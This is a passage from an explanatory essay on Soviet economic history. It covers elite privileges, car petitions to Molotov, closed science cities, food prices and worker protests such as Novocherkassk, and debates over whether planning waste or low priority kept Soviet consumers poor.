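Kalinina, in *Food and Manufactured Goods Supply of the Party Nomenclature in West Siberia*, finds that differences grew after the war among officials in nomenklatura posts, which the party filled by appointment. A special department of the health ministry ran separate hospitals and clinics for senior officials.

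### Why not just pay officials more?

For *Privilege in the Soviet Union* (1978), the sociologist Mervyn Matthews interviewed émigrés to study how the Soviet elite lived. Few of them had belonged to it, but most had worked in professions and could describe other people's lives as well as their own. He defined the elite as people whose main job paid at least 400–500 rubles a month, three to four times the average wage in 1972. According to Bergson's summary, quoted by Nintil, about one employee in 500 earned that much. Including income from second jobs and private work might raise the figure to one in 100.

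The elite received many of their benefits as privileges rather than pay, and Bergson suggested three reasons why the leaders preferred this to raising salaries. Large salaries would have been more conspicuous and might have angered people. They would also have been worth little unless the shops had more to sell, which was hard to achieve under central planning. And a privilege constantly reminded its holder that he depended on the people who had granted it. Bergson called this conjecture, but shortages do seem to have made privileges more powerful, because an official who lost his post might have had savings but nowhere to buy good food with them.

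Some shops sold scarce goods to people outside the elite who had something the state wanted. From 1930 to 1936 anyone could buy food at the Torgsin shops with foreign currency, gold or silver, and some people traded in their wedding rings. The government used the proceeds to import industrial machinery.

From the late 1950s a chain called Beriozka sold scarce goods for foreign currency or special certificates. *Shopping in Beriozka* (Ivanova, 2013) describes how Soviet citizens who worked abroad could exchange their foreign earnings for these certificates. Until 1977, certificates for Western currencies bought the most, those for the currencies of developing countries bought less, and those for the currencies of other socialist countries bought the least. An engineer's access to scarce goods could therefore depend on which country the state had sent him to.

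### Who got a car?

Cars are the best-documented privilege because petitions for them survive in the archives. Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, studied 557 requests for cars and trucks that organisations and individuals sent to the government in 1933. Planners distributed most vehicles through quarterly plans, but anyone could write directly to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government. He and two deputies decided these requests and rejected about two-thirds of them outright.

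The study tests two explanations for their choices. If Molotov's commission was planning the economy, it should have favoured requests that would raise output the most. If it was giving gifts in return for loyalty, it should have favoured people who were politically useful. In both cases, it had to solve the same kind of problem:

maximise Σ *Wᵢ*(*Vᵢ*/*Rᵢ*)^θ, subject to Σ*Vᵢ* = vehicles available

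Here *Rᵢ* is the number of vehicles that petitioner *i* asked for, *Vᵢ* is the number received, and *Wᵢ* is the weight the commission gave the request. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra vehicle for the same petitioner matters less to the commission than the one before. One explanation is that the petitioner's expected output determines *Wᵢ*, and the other is that the petitioner's political importance does.

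Lazarev and Gregory found strong support for the gift explanation and none for the planning one. Petitioners did better if they were famous, had a top leader's support, or signed with their own name instead of their organisation's. Economic arguments did not help and may have hurt. Requests that a planning agency supported did no better than others. The small group of celebrities and petitioners with a top leader's support did remarkably well, but excluding them barely changed the other results.

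| Petitioners | Requests | Successful | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities and people with a top leader's support | 21 | 19 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 536 | 157 | 29 |

Being in Moscow seems to have helped too. Young Communists from Poltava, in Ukraine, spent two weeks in Moscow looking for support and met one of Molotov's deputies, but got nothing. The Moscow news agency TASS also failed the first time it asked for cars. A month later its director, who had evidently heard that more were available, asked again and got them.

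The Communist Party asked for 3 percent of the vehicles requested and received 12.5 percent of those supplied. Research institutions asked for 1.3 percent and received 6.4 percent. Heavy industry asked for 2.2 percent and received 1.1 percent, but it had already received 17.9 percent of the vehicles in the quarterly plans, so this does not mean it ranked low overall.

Economic arguments may also have failed because Molotov seldom saw them. An adviser named Gorbachev (probably no relation to the later leader) sorted most of the requests. He typically underlined the petitioner's name and the number of vehicles but left out detailed calculations of how they would be used, so the commission had little basis for choosing the most productive use. Lazarev and Gregory think the leaders also disliked being bound by rules, because a car they had to provide under a rule would not be a gift.

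The results leave a lot of room for chance in who got a vehicle. When the 21 favoured petitioners are excluded, the statistical model correctly identifies about three-quarters of the failed petitions but only about half the successful ones. The study compares the process to a lottery in which the leaders chose who could take part. It covers a single year and includes trucks, which most petitioners wanted for work, so it is better evidence of how leaders handed out a scarce good than of how officials lived.

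Petitions became more important over time, accounting for more than 30 percent of vehicle transactions by 1940. Planned distribution was also disorderly. In *The wheels of a command economy*, Lazarev and Gregory describe wholesalers who kept vehicles for themselves and decrees that overturned the quarterly plans.

Later leaders tried to limit the use of official cars, but *Campaigns to regularize the use by official cars in the USSR* finds that none of the attempts from the 1950s to the 1980s achieved much. By then a car had become a sign of rank, and the privileged minority who had one did not want to give it up.

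### Were Soviet officials rich?

Soviet officials were rich compared with other Soviet citizens, but most were not rich by Western standards. Osokina finds that in the 1930s even the ruling class could barely live as comfortably as the upper middle class in capitalist countries, although it had far more power than Western elites.

A rough calculation for the 1970s gives a similar answer. If average Soviet consumption was about a third of the American level, someone who consumed three to four times the Soviet average would have lived about as well as an average American or slightly better. The calculation uses pay as a guide to consumption and leaves out the dacha, the special shops and the official car. It also covers only people who had just entered Matthews's elite, and the few hundred families at the top lived much better. But even they could not legally own a factory or build up a large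 fortune.

The elite could pass on some advantages to their children, mainly through education. Children of the elite and of highly skilled specialists such as engineers made up about 14 percent of the population, but took 31.5 to 51 percent of the places at the universities with available figures. According to Nintil, Bergson still thought parents' status mattered less for children's careers in the Soviet Union than in the West.

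Officials accepted this modest standard of living for decades, perhaps because they believed the country was catching up. An opinion article, PONARS Eurasia's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014), argues that a Soviet minister in 1964 could see that a minister in a poor capitalist country was far richer and not envy him, because Soviet science and living standards were advancing quickly. When the Soviet Union stopped catching up with the West, that comparison became harder to bear. The article illustrates this with an invented story and offers no surveys or diaries showing what officials thought. Under Stalin, officials also had reason to be afraid. Gregory and Harrison point out that by purging people who might be disloyal, he made it easier to keep his promises to those who remained.

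### Closed cities and science towns

The ranking of cities continued after rationing ended. Moscow, Leningrad and many towns closed to outsiders had much better supplies than most of the country. In the winter of 1936–37, peasants travelled up to 200 kilometres to Penza to buy bread. Decades later, people from provincial towns still travelled long distances to Moscow to buy meat, on what they called "sausage trains".

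Ozersk was a closed city in the southern Urals. The government built it in the late 1940s for workers at the Mayak plant, which made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The city was not on public maps, and outsiders knew it only by a postal code, Chelyabinsk-40. It was fenced and guarded, and in the early years residents could rarely leave.

In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compares Ozersk with Richland, the American town that served the Hanford plutonium plant. She argues that both governments offered plutonium workers a similar bargain. Families got good flats, full shops and good schools in return for accepting secrecy, surveillance and danger. Many people in Ozersk came to value the fence because it kept out crime and outsiders who might buy up the food.

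They could not judge this bargain properly, because secrecy also hid the risks. Many workers received very high doses of radiation in the first years. The plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River from 1949, and in 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated a long strip of land. Officials eventually moved more than 10,000 people away. Villagers downstream and downwind were exposed to radiation without getting the flats or the food. The soldiers and prisoners who did much of the building did not share equally in the benefits either.

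Akademgorodok, a research centre the government founded near Novosibirsk in Siberia in 1957, offered scientists better terms. It was not a closed city, and researchers who moved there could get a flat far sooner than in Moscow. For some years they could also talk and work more freely. Housing still depended on rank, with senior academicians in detached houses and junior researchers in ordinary blocks.

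In *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, the economists Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) compare Russia's science cities with places that were similar when the science cities were founded. The science cities are now more innovative and productive, and they have more highly skilled workers, who are better paid. The economists found that extra public money today does not explain the difference. They think that skilled people stayed, attracted others and became more productive by working near one another.

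The comparison is more convincing because the government chose the sites largely for military and strategic reasons. If it had picked towns that were already likely to prosper, the study would have exaggerated the effect. Schweiger and colleagues also report in an earlier draft that the matched towns had been developing similarly beforehand, and that the advantage survived massive cuts in state research funding after 1991.

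These results do not show that the science cities were worth building. Some of their skilled workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so part of the cities' gain came at the expense of other towns. The economists note in a summary for CEPR, an economic research network, that without lasting effects, policies like this are as likely to do harm overall as good. Even with lasting effects, Soviet families who went without a refrigerator in 1960 did not benefit from higher wages in a science city fifty years later.

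### Rewards, incentives or both?

Privileges served different purposes. Those for nuclear scientists were mainly meant to attract people with rare skills to remote and dangerous places. Molotov's gifts of cars look more like rewards for loyalty, since he gave so little weight to how useful the cars would be. Ration categories served both purposes to some extent, favouring steelworkers and engineers, whose work the leaders needed, and the secret police officers who protected the leaders' power.

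Few of these privileges rewarded people for working harder. Stalin tried to reward harder work in the 1930s through the Stakhanovite movement, which paid workers steeply rising rates when they exceeded their targets. According to Gregory and Harrison, he gave it up because other workers began to expect higher pay and because he feared inflation. Closed shops partly avoided raising such expectations, because outsiders did not know exactly what was on sale.

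Scarce skills also gave some people bargaining power that most households lacked. Stalin needed physicists and engineers to build an atomic bomb, whereas he could let a clerk's ration fall without weakening his arsenal. A physicist's family ate well partly because the state could not replace the physicist. This is one reason to ask whether an AI planner would reduce a ruler's need to reward such people.

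## When did Soviet leaders spend on consumers to keep the peace?

Soviet leaders could let one worker go hungry, but they depended on workers as a whole. If enough workers slowed down, went on strike or rioted, the leaders would lose output and perhaps control. They therefore had to allow at least enough consumption to keep people working and obedient, a minimum called the consumption floor here. The best evidence of its level comes from times when workers protested or leaders feared they would.

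### Ration cuts and strikes in 1932

In April 1932 thousands of textile workers in the Ivanovo region, north-east of Moscow, went on strike after the government cut their rations by roughly a third or more. In the town of Vichuga a crowd stormed the police station and party offices, and police shot at least one person dead. Stalin sent Kaganovich, who ended the strikes with extra food and arrests. In May the government lowered its grain collection target, which left less grain to trade abroad for machinery. It also let peasants sell food at market prices once they had met their delivery quotas to the state. Food was so short that the government might have made these changes even without the strikes.

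These concessions did not save the peasants, millions of whom starved over the next year. Hunger in a factory town could stop production and cause a riot within days, but starving villagers could do little to threaten the government.

### Why underfed workers were expensive

Stalin had a reason to feed workers even when they were not protesting. He called trade "the most complicated ministry", and Gregory and Harrison found in the archives that consumer supplies were among the most frequent items on the Politburo's agenda. Its members set shop prices, decided what shops would stock, and even chose which new shops to open.

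Gregory explains this with a model in which better-fed workers work harder. The number of workers is fixed, because the law required able-bodied people to work and there were enough jobs for all of them. Their total effort *E* depends on how much they consume, *W*, and how harshly the state coerces them, *C*. Output *Q* depends on effort. The ruler wants as much as possible left over for investment and defence:

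surplus = *Q*(*E*(*W*, *C*)) − *W*

Invented figures show what follows.

| Workers' consumption | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 95 | 45 |
| 60 | 110 | 50 |
| 70 | 115 | 45 |

Suppose that cutting workers' consumption from 60 units to 50 would reduce output by 15. Even a ruler who cared nothing for workers would let them consume 60, because the cut would lose more than it saved. This resembles the fair-wage theory that the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen developed for market economies, in which people work less hard when they think their pay is unfairly low. If workers do respond this way, a leader who promises them more and doesn't deliver may get less work out of them than one who promised nothing.

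The Politburo cut the investment budget twice, in 1933 and 1937, although building factories was its main aim. Gregory and Harrison think it did so to protect workers' consumption, and they reject the idea that Stalin had occasional humanitarian impulses. The Politburo cited inflation and rising building costs. Inflation reduces what wages can buy, so this fits their explanation, but it also fits an ordinary worry about overspending.

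The floor on consumption still let Stalin divert a lot of output from consumers. *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (Gregory and Harrison, 2004) reports that he moved nearly 30 percent of national output from private consumption to investment and government purchases between 1928 and 1937. He also used coercion to get more work for the same food. From 1940, a court could convict a worker for arriving more than 20 minutes late. But Gregory and Harrison doubt that this coercion increased investment, and suggest that the economy did better once Stalin's successors relaxed it.

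### Malenkov's programme of 1953

Stalin died in March 1953. That summer East German workers rose up after their government raised output norms, and prisoners went on strike in several Soviet labour camps. In August Malenkov promised more consumer goods. The Soviet government also raised the prices it paid farms and cut the tax on household plots by about half.

There was no comparable revolt among free Soviet workers, so the new leaders were probably acting partly out of caution and partly to win support against each other. They also had a practical reason because, as the CIA later pointed out, replacing forced labour with normal employment meant paying realistic wages and supplying more food, clothing and housing. In terms of Gregory's model, they were using less coercion, so they needed to provide more consumption to get the same effort.

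The published defence budget fell by about 9 percent in 1954, but the published figures were misleading, so this is weak evidence of a real cut. Khrushchev attacked Malenkov for neglecting heavy industry, and Malenkov lost his post as head of government in February 1955. The published defence budget rose by about 12 percent that year. Khrushchev himself later put more resources into farming and housing, so Malenkov's fall did not bring back Stalin's priorities.

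### Novocherkassk, June 1962

On 31 May 1962 Soviet radio announced that meat would cost about a third more and butter 25 percent more. The government needed the money to pay farms higher prices. The next morning, managers at the electric locomotive works in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, told workers about new output norms and pay rates. *The Novocherkassk massacre* (Turovsky, 2017) reports that some would now earn a third less. At the new prices, those workers could buy only about half as much meat as before.

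A small group of workers demanded an explanation. When one complained about meat, the factory director reportedly told them to eat liver pies. Within hours hundreds had stopped work. They blocked the main railway line to the south, halted a passenger train and hung a banner asking for meat, butter and higher pay. Khrushchev sent two senior colleagues, Frol Kozlov and Anastas Mikoyan. On the morning of 2 June he told Kozlov to promise the workers nothing.

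That morning thousands of people marched towards the party offices in the city centre, carrying red flags and a portrait of Lenin. Tanks blocked the bridge on their route. The local commander, General Matvei Shaposhnikov, had told his men to unload their weapons. When his superior, General Issa Pliev, ordered him to attack with tanks, he replied, "I see no enemy that our tanks ought to attack." The marchers went past, some climbing over the tanks. Shaposhnikov later said that thousands would have died if he had obeyed. This is largely his own account, given in the late 1980s, although an aide to Pliev also remembered the call. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Forgotten Hero*, Pliev had opposed using troops until the defence minister ordered him to.

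In the city centre, some of the crowd broke into the party building and beat guards. About 50 others forced their way into the police station to free people arrested earlier. During a struggle over a gun, soldiers shot a protester and then fired at people running away. By one account, five people died at the station. Around 1,000 more were in the main square, most of them standing peacefully in the shade, when gunfire hit the square for three or four minutes. The dead included passers-by.

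Turovsky, using KGB data, counts 26 dead and 87 injured, and OSA Archivum's *A Massacre under Khrushchev* has the same figures. Siegelbaum, in *Novocherkassk Massacre*, counts 24 dead. Who gave the order to fire is still uncertain. Alexander Shelepin, another party leader in the city that day, blamed Kozlov but said Kozlov could not have given the order without Khrushchev's consent. Soldiers told investigators in the 1990s that their orders had allowed only blanks.

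The authorities laid new asphalt over bloodstains that fire hoses could not wash away. Police secretly buried the bodies in cemeteries across the region, often in other people's graves, and signed pledges of silence on pain of death. Courts convicted between 112 and 117 people, depending on the source, and sentenced seven to death. One crane operator, who had reached the square only after the shooting, received a ten-year sentence, later reduced to five. By her account, a general had asked her to go out on the balcony and persuade the crowd to leave. Shaposhnikov had to leave the army, and the party expelled him after the KGB found that he had been writing anonymous letters about the massacre.

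People across the country complained about the new prices, and some called for strikes, but Siegelbaum finds that only the Novocherkassk workers walked out and seized their factory's offices. He points to the new work norms and the director's insult as reasons. A rise in food prices was therefore not enough by itself to cause a revolt.

### Twenty-nine years without a food price rise

The government kept the 1962 price increases, but it did not openly raise the shop prices of basic foods again until 1991, despite the growing cost of subsidies.

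A fairly small price increase might have shortened the queues. The CIA estimated that if the 1980 targets for meat and milk had been met, people would have spent another 3.7 billion rubles on them, about 1 percent of household spending. Raising the prices of livestock products by 15 percent would have absorbed roughly the same amount. Fifteen percent may be too low, because better quality explained at most about half of the gap between farmers' market and state shop prices. The leaders still preferred queues, which they thought less dangerous than higher prices.

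Soviet leaders were much less careful about other prices. The government raised the prices of alcohol, tobacco and some non-food goods several times from 1977. Muscovites knew about one set of increases in September 1981 almost a week ahead, yet American diplomats saw only a few cases of panic buying and scuffling, mostly outside alcohol shops. The government also raised some food prices indirectly. Shops with plenty of the more expensive kinds of bread often had none of the cheapest. So the leaders protected the official prices of a few basic foods more than the overall cost of living.

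### Solidarity and Andropov

In the summer of 1980 higher meat prices set off strikes in Poland that led to Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members. Soviet leaders were worried, but the CIA found that they did not move resources to consumers. As growth slowed, they put energy, transport and heavy industry first. They promised the Food Programme, sent more scarce goods to workers at large factories and talked more about the role of trade unions.

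The same happened in Estonia, where people probably knew more about Western living standards than anyone else in the Soviet Union. In late 1981, leaflets there called for a one-hour general strike. The republic's party leader said officials responded with propaganda, and they don't seem to have sent more food.

The leaders kept paying for food from abroad. In 1981 imports made up about 14 percent of food sales in shops, and in 1982 imported meat, dairy products and feed provided about a fifth of the supply of livestock products. The foreign currency spent on these imports could have bought machinery instead.

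When Andropov took over in November 1982, real consumption had almost stopped growing. He promised little, telling factory workers that the state could provide only "as many goods as are produced". He tried to raise output through discipline, and an August 1983 decree punished absence and drunkenness with lost pay and holidays, demotion or dismissal. He also chose not to speed up grain imports, although the country could have afforded it. Planners had lowered the official "rational norms" for how much meat and milk people should consume.

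The CIA concluded in December 1983 that Soviet leaders would try hard to stop consumption from falling, but that they did not consider rapid improvement urgent. It did not expect large protests. It thought people were more likely to lose interest in their work, drink more and trade illegally.

### The miners' strikes of 1989

Under Gorbachev people became more willing to complain openly, and angry shoppers confronted him during a trip to Siberia in 1988. The CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Soviet Economy in 1988* (1989) describes how he then gave consumption much higher priority in the 1989 plan. The government cut state investment for the first time since the Second World War, promised to reduce defence spending by 14.2 percent over two years, and put off reform of shop prices indefinitely. No earlier episode had led to such a large planned shift from other sectors to consumers.

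These decisions came before the largest strikes. In July 1989 coal miners in Siberia stopped work, and the strike spread to Ukraine, the far north and Kazakhstan. Several hundred thousand miners took part. They wanted soap, food, housing, better pay and more control for the mines over their own output. The government negotiated, sent supplies and promised much of what they asked for, rather than sending troops to shoot them.

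Shortages grew worse anyway, and sending soap to the mines from Soviet stocks left less for other towns. Miners struck again in 1991, this time calling for Gorbachev to resign. When the government finally raised food prices that April, roughly tripling the price of meat, tens of thousands of workers in Minsk went on strike.

### Was there a social contract?

Some political scientists describe the period after Stalin as a "social contract", in which the state provided secure jobs, stable prices and cheap services, and people accepted its rule in return. Peter Hauslohner applied this idea to Gorbachev's reforms in 1987. In *The Soviet Social Contract and Why It Failed* (1993), Linda Cook looked for times when leaders had to spend more or give up another policy to keep the bargain. Her case studies of job security, shop prices and subsidised services support the thesis for the Brezhnev years.

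Using archival evidence, Cook and Dimitrov found in *The Social Contract Revisited* (2017) that communist leaders catered to consumers as part of a strategy to stay in office. In *Building communism by numbers*, Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger describe the 1961 party programme as a contract whose welfare targets people could check. On that view, citizens could use Khrushchev's own targets to see that he had failed to deliver.

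The word "contract" is misleading, since citizens could not negotiate the terms or vote the leaders out. The thesis also explains what leaders did better than how people reacted. It implies that people will protest when the state stops paying, but most Soviet citizens stayed quiet when consumption stopped growing in the early 1980s. In *The Rise, Fall and Post-Soviet Transformation of the Rural Social Contract*, Wegren describes a harder case for the thesis, in which state support for Russian farming fell after 1991 and rural living standards plunged, but rural people did not revolt. Wegren argues that a new contract had replaced the old one. But if a contract can explain why people stay quiet both when the state pays and when it stops, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the thesis.

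### Fear, belief, low expectations or habit?

Repression explains part of the calm. After Novocherkassk, workers elsewhere heard only rumours, and witnesses stayed silent for decades. Large strikes came when Gorbachev's government had become less repressive, though shortages were also getting worse. But repression does not explain why leaders who had shot protesters went on to spend so much on cheap meat. They may have done so because they could not be sure their own forces would obey. General Shaposhnikov had refused to attack the protesters in 1962, and another general might refuse next time. A ruler who could automate both work and policing might have less to fear from unrest.

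The leaders also believed in some of what they provided. Basic rents had not changed since 1928, so the unrest at Novocherkassk can't be why they were low. Both leaders and citizens saw full employment as part of socialism, and the CIA thought fear of unemployment helped bind people to the state. Full employment also gave Andropov a reason to avoid deeper reforms, which might have put people out of work. Despite these beliefs, Khrushchev raised food prices in 1962.

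Low expectations also helped keep the peace, because people who had lived through the war could see that life had improved. The CIA expected this effect to weaken as memories of the war faded and people born after it made up more of the population.

Habit is the weakest explanation for why shop prices were still frozen in the late 1980s. It may have been enough in the 1960s, since leaving a price alone is easier than changing it. But Gorbachev's government had planned to reform shop prices and deliberately postponed the reform when consumers became angry.

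### How strong was the floor?

Under Stalin, the minimum living standard that leaders protected was very low for factory workers, and peasants had almost no protection. The minimum rose after 1953, as his successors used less force and promised more. By the 1980s, leaders were reluctant to let consumption fall at all, but this gave them little reason to share further growth with consumers or improve the quality of goods. Even the threat of Solidarity in Poland did not make them take resources from heavy industry.

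Strikes alone were too rare to make Soviet leaders maintain a minimum standard of living, and the police could arrest strike leaders. Workers could also quietly stop trying, and the police could not force them to work carefully. The CIA thought the government was less equipped to handle this apathy than occasional unrest, and that apathy could do more damage in a slowing economy.

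## Were consumers poor because planning was wasteful or because rulers ranked them low?

Household consumption depended on how much the country produced and on how much of it households received:

household consumption = total output × households' share

Suppose output is 100 and households get 55 percent of it. They would get 66 if better planning raised output by a fifth, or if output stayed at 100 and the leaders raised the households' share to 66 percent. In practice the two causes overlapped, because the leaders' choices also affected output. A steelworks that builders never finished reduced the households' share during construction and added nothing to output later.

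### What kind of dictator was Stalin?

Gregory describes four models of a Soviet dictator. The last column below gives the reason for household poverty that each model implies.

| Model | How the ruler behaves | Why households go short |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific planner | Sets general aims and leaves the rest to experts | The experts can't plan well enough |
| Stationary bandit | Expects to rule for a long time, so invests heavily | Investment comes before consumption |
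| Selfish dictator | Hands out goods to buy political support | Goods go to people the ruler needs |
| Referee | Settles disputes among powerful ministries and regions | No powerful group represents households |

Official Soviet writing presented the leadership as a scientific planner, but the archives show Stalin and the Politburo deciding thousands of small matters themselves. The Politburo considered about 3,000 issues a year, and the agenda for its meeting on 5 March 1932 had 171 items. Stalin's letters deal with executions and foreign policy, but also with vegetable growing near Moscow and whether a bridge should have one lane or two. His colleagues had reason to refer decisions to him, since they would then be blamed less if things went wrong. In September 1933 he complained that their paperwork was piling up to his chest, but a few weeks later he berated them for distributing tractors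 against his instructions.

Stalin sometimes acted as a referee, as when three party leaders each proposed themselves as transport minister and he made the choice. But Gregory found that Stalin usually controlled the interest groups rather than giving in to them. Stalin accused Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, of using the working class's foreign currency reserves to pay for his own failings.

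Some evidence also supports the selfish dictator model. In the early 1930s Stalin angrily ordered grain for western Georgia, in his native republic and strongest power base, while elsewhere he treated "feigning hunger" as a counter-revolutionary offence. Gregory and Lazarev's study of car petitions also found that leaders gave vehicles as political gifts. Even so, Gregory concluded that Stalin tried to limit such gifts and was mostly a stationary bandit. These findings are compatible because a few hundred vehicles mattered little compared with the investment budget.

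If Gregory is right, Stalin held consumption down on purpose. But his government also wasted much of what it took from consumers. Many investment projects had no cost estimates, although the rules required them. When Gosplan or the finance ministry tried to control costs, other ministries accused them of sabotaging vital projects. The archives are richest for the years up to the early 1950s, so there is less evidence about which model fits Stalin's successors.

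### Could other policies have left people better off in the 1930s?

Economists have used models to estimate what would have happened under different policies. In *Faulty Foundations*, Hunter and Szyrmer (1992) reconstructed the Soviet economy year by year from 1928 to 1940, with twelve producing sectors and six final uses, including rural consumption, urban consumption and defence. The figures in their model must be consistent from year to year. Output in 1935, for example, can't exceed what that year's factories and machines could produce, and the number of factories and machines depends on earlier investment. Hunter and Szyrmer then changed one policy at a time and recalculated the results.

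Hunter and Szyrmer concluded that collectivisation was a mistake. They also found that if Stalin had built heavy industry more slowly, living standards could have been higher throughout the 1930s and the country better able to resist invasion. If they are right, his policies were wasteful even by his own standards, since households made sacrifices that left the country weaker. Their model leaves out politics, and it assumes that Stalin could have changed one policy without having to change others.

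Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, is more favourable to heavy industry. He simulated the economy with about fifty equations and compared three policies:

- **Heavy industry.** In the 1920s about 7 percent of producer goods went into making more producer goods. By the mid-1930s it was 23 percent.
- **Soft budgets.** The state gave firms output targets and enough credit to meet them, even if they made losses.
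- **Collectivisation.** The alternative was to keep the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, under which peasants farmed for themselves and sold their produce on markets.

The table adds these policies one at a time. Output is in billions of 1937 rubles.

| Policies | Simulated output, 1939 | Change from the row above, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 240.6 | |
| Heavy industry | 290.3 | +21 |
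| Heavy industry and soft budgets | 348.3 | +20 |
| All three | 364.6 | +5 |

Actual output was 200.9 billion rubles in 1928 and 344.9 billion in 1939.

Soft budgets raised output in the 1930s because the countryside had more workers than it needed. Suppose a factory worker would earn 100 rubles but add only 60 rubles of output. A firm that had to cover its costs would not hire him, but a firm with a soft budget would hire him despite the loss. If he had been producing almost nothing on a farm, national output would rise by nearly 60 rubles. Soft budgets became wasteful once labour was scarce.

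Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, also found that putting more producer goods into heavy industry raised consumption per person by 1940, because the larger industry could equip more consumer goods factories. This conflicts with Hunter and Szyrmer's conclusion, although their figures for what actually happened imply much the same rise in consumption per person as Allen's. Allen says in the 2001 article that collectivisation had slightly raised consumption by 1939, but in his other summary he calls it counterproductive for consumption.

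The results depend partly on assumptions that Allen (1997), in *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*, sets out. The one about farm output without collectivisation, which critics dispute, puts it 51 percent higher in 1933 and 16 percent higher in 1939. Another assumption makes heavy investment look better, because efficiency in the model rises automatically as the country builds more capital:

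efficiency relative to 1928 = (capital ÷ capital in 1928)^0.25

Doubling the capital stock therefore raises output by about 19 percent, on top of what the extra capital itself produces. If managers ran many of the new factories badly, the model overstates the benefits of building them.

In *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, the economist Anton Cheremukhin and three colleagues treated the Soviet economy as a market economy with barriers between farming and industry. They worked out how large the barriers would have to be to produce the economy's actual results, then compared those results with a projection of how Russia would have grown under the tsars.

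In Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Sergei Guriev explains that industrialisation had so much potential because agriculture initially employed 87 percent of workers but produced only 48 percent of output. The average worker elsewhere produced about seven times as much. If productivity in each sector had stayed the same, moving 20 percent of all workers out of farming would have raised output by 69 percent. But Stalin's policies badly damaged productivity in both sectors, and the economy did only slightly better than the tsarist projection. In the model Guriev developed with three colleagues, output per person in 1940 would have been about 50 percent above the actual Soviet level if tsarist Russia had removed its monopolies and barriers to new firms.

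The working paper behind this study, *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), estimates that Stalin's policies lowered people's welfare in 1928–40, compared with the tsarist projection, by as much as a 24 percent cut in consumption would have. After 1940, they raised it by as much as a 16 percent increase would have. For someone born in 1928, the net effect is a loss of about 1 percent, not counting the repression. The later gain is less certain, because it depends on projecting both economies past 1940.

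### How much output did planning waste?

Planning could waste resources by sending them to the wrong industries or by letting factories use them badly. Padma Desai and Ricardo Martin estimated the first kind of waste in a 1983 article. By their estimates, Soviet industry could have produced roughly 3 to 10 percent more by moving capital and labour between its branches, and this loss grew over time. Robert Whitesell asked, in the title of a 1990 article, why the Soviet economy appeared to be allocatively efficient, meaning that it seemed to divide resources among industries about as well as market economies did.

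These studies leave out most of what Soviet shoppers complained about. A factory can have the right number of workers and machines and still make ugly shoes. The estimates also cover only industry, so they miss food that rotted on farms, and they don't measure slow innovation.

Soviet firms had strong reasons to use resources badly. Harrison explains that the state took most of a successful firm's profits and covered an unsuccessful firm's losses. Planners might even give new investment to a firm that repeatedly lost money. A manager who secretly kept spare workers and materials could meet the plan more easily, and planners had no automatic way to find out.

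This second kind of waste seems to have been larger. In a 1987 article, Bergson estimated that output per worker was about 25 to 34 percent lower in the Soviet Union and three other socialist countries than in Western market economies, after allowing for differences in capital and land. He compared only eleven countries, and factors other than planning may explain some of the gap.

Waste also grew over time. The table shows average yearly growth in percent, from figures that Allen reproduces. Productivity here means output per unit of labour, capital and land combined.

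| Period | Output | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was still adding capital at more than 6 percent a year, but many of the new machines had nobody to run them. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12.2 percent in 1985. Allen blames the slowdown in growth on investment decisions. Leaders spent huge sums modernising old factories they should have closed, and developing Siberian oil and minerals when they could have used less energy and traded more. He thinks managers largely carried out the plans, but the plans made little sense.

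Allen's explanation is hard to classify as either waste or low priority. Better planning methods might have shown the leaders that these projects would produce poor returns. But if the leaders had insisted on the projects anyway, a more efficient planner would only have finished them sooner.

### Why didn't better computation fix the plan?

Soviet mathematicians had a method for reducing some of this waste before they had computers. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, who had been helping a plywood enterprise divide work among its machines, published an early form of linear programming. It finds the best use of limited resources when the goal and the limits are simple sums. He shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

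Suppose a factory makes pots with lids. Each hour, machine A can make 20 pots or 10 lids, and machine B can make 30 pots or 30 lids. If each machine makes its own matching pots and lids, the factory produces about 21.7 sets an hour. If A makes only pots and B spends 50 minutes of each hour on lids and 10 on pots, the factory produces 25 sets an hour, which is 15 percent more.

The calculation also shows how much extra time on each machine is worth. An extra minute on A would add a sixth of a set, and an extra minute on B would add a quarter. Kantorovich wanted planners to use such values for the whole economy, so they could see what they gave up by using steel or machinery in one place rather than another. Many orthodox economists objected because the values resembled market prices and seemed to contradict Marx's theory that value comes from labour.

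In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev, proposed a national network called OGAS that would link thousands of computer centres and help manage the economy. In 1970 the Politburo approved only a much weaker version, and ministries kept building separate systems that were often incompatible. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), argues that rivalry between officials did more to defeat the network than poor technology did. The finance ministry and the statistical agency, among others, had their own interests to protect.

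Technology was still a serious limit, since even in the early 1980s Gosplan's computers could not handle a large enough model. But more computing power would not have made the data reliable. Harrison notes that statistics become distorted when officials use them to control people. If a factory that could make 110 tractors reports that it can make only 100, even a perfect algorithm will plan for 100.

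Gosplan's organisation made it harder to impose a calculated plan. According to the CIA, Gosplan's industrial departments often hired staff from the ministries they were supposed to check, and represented their industries in disputes. Central planners who found an inconsistency could suggest solutions but could not change a ministry's plan on their own. A ministry that expected to lose resources under a better plan could therefore resist it.

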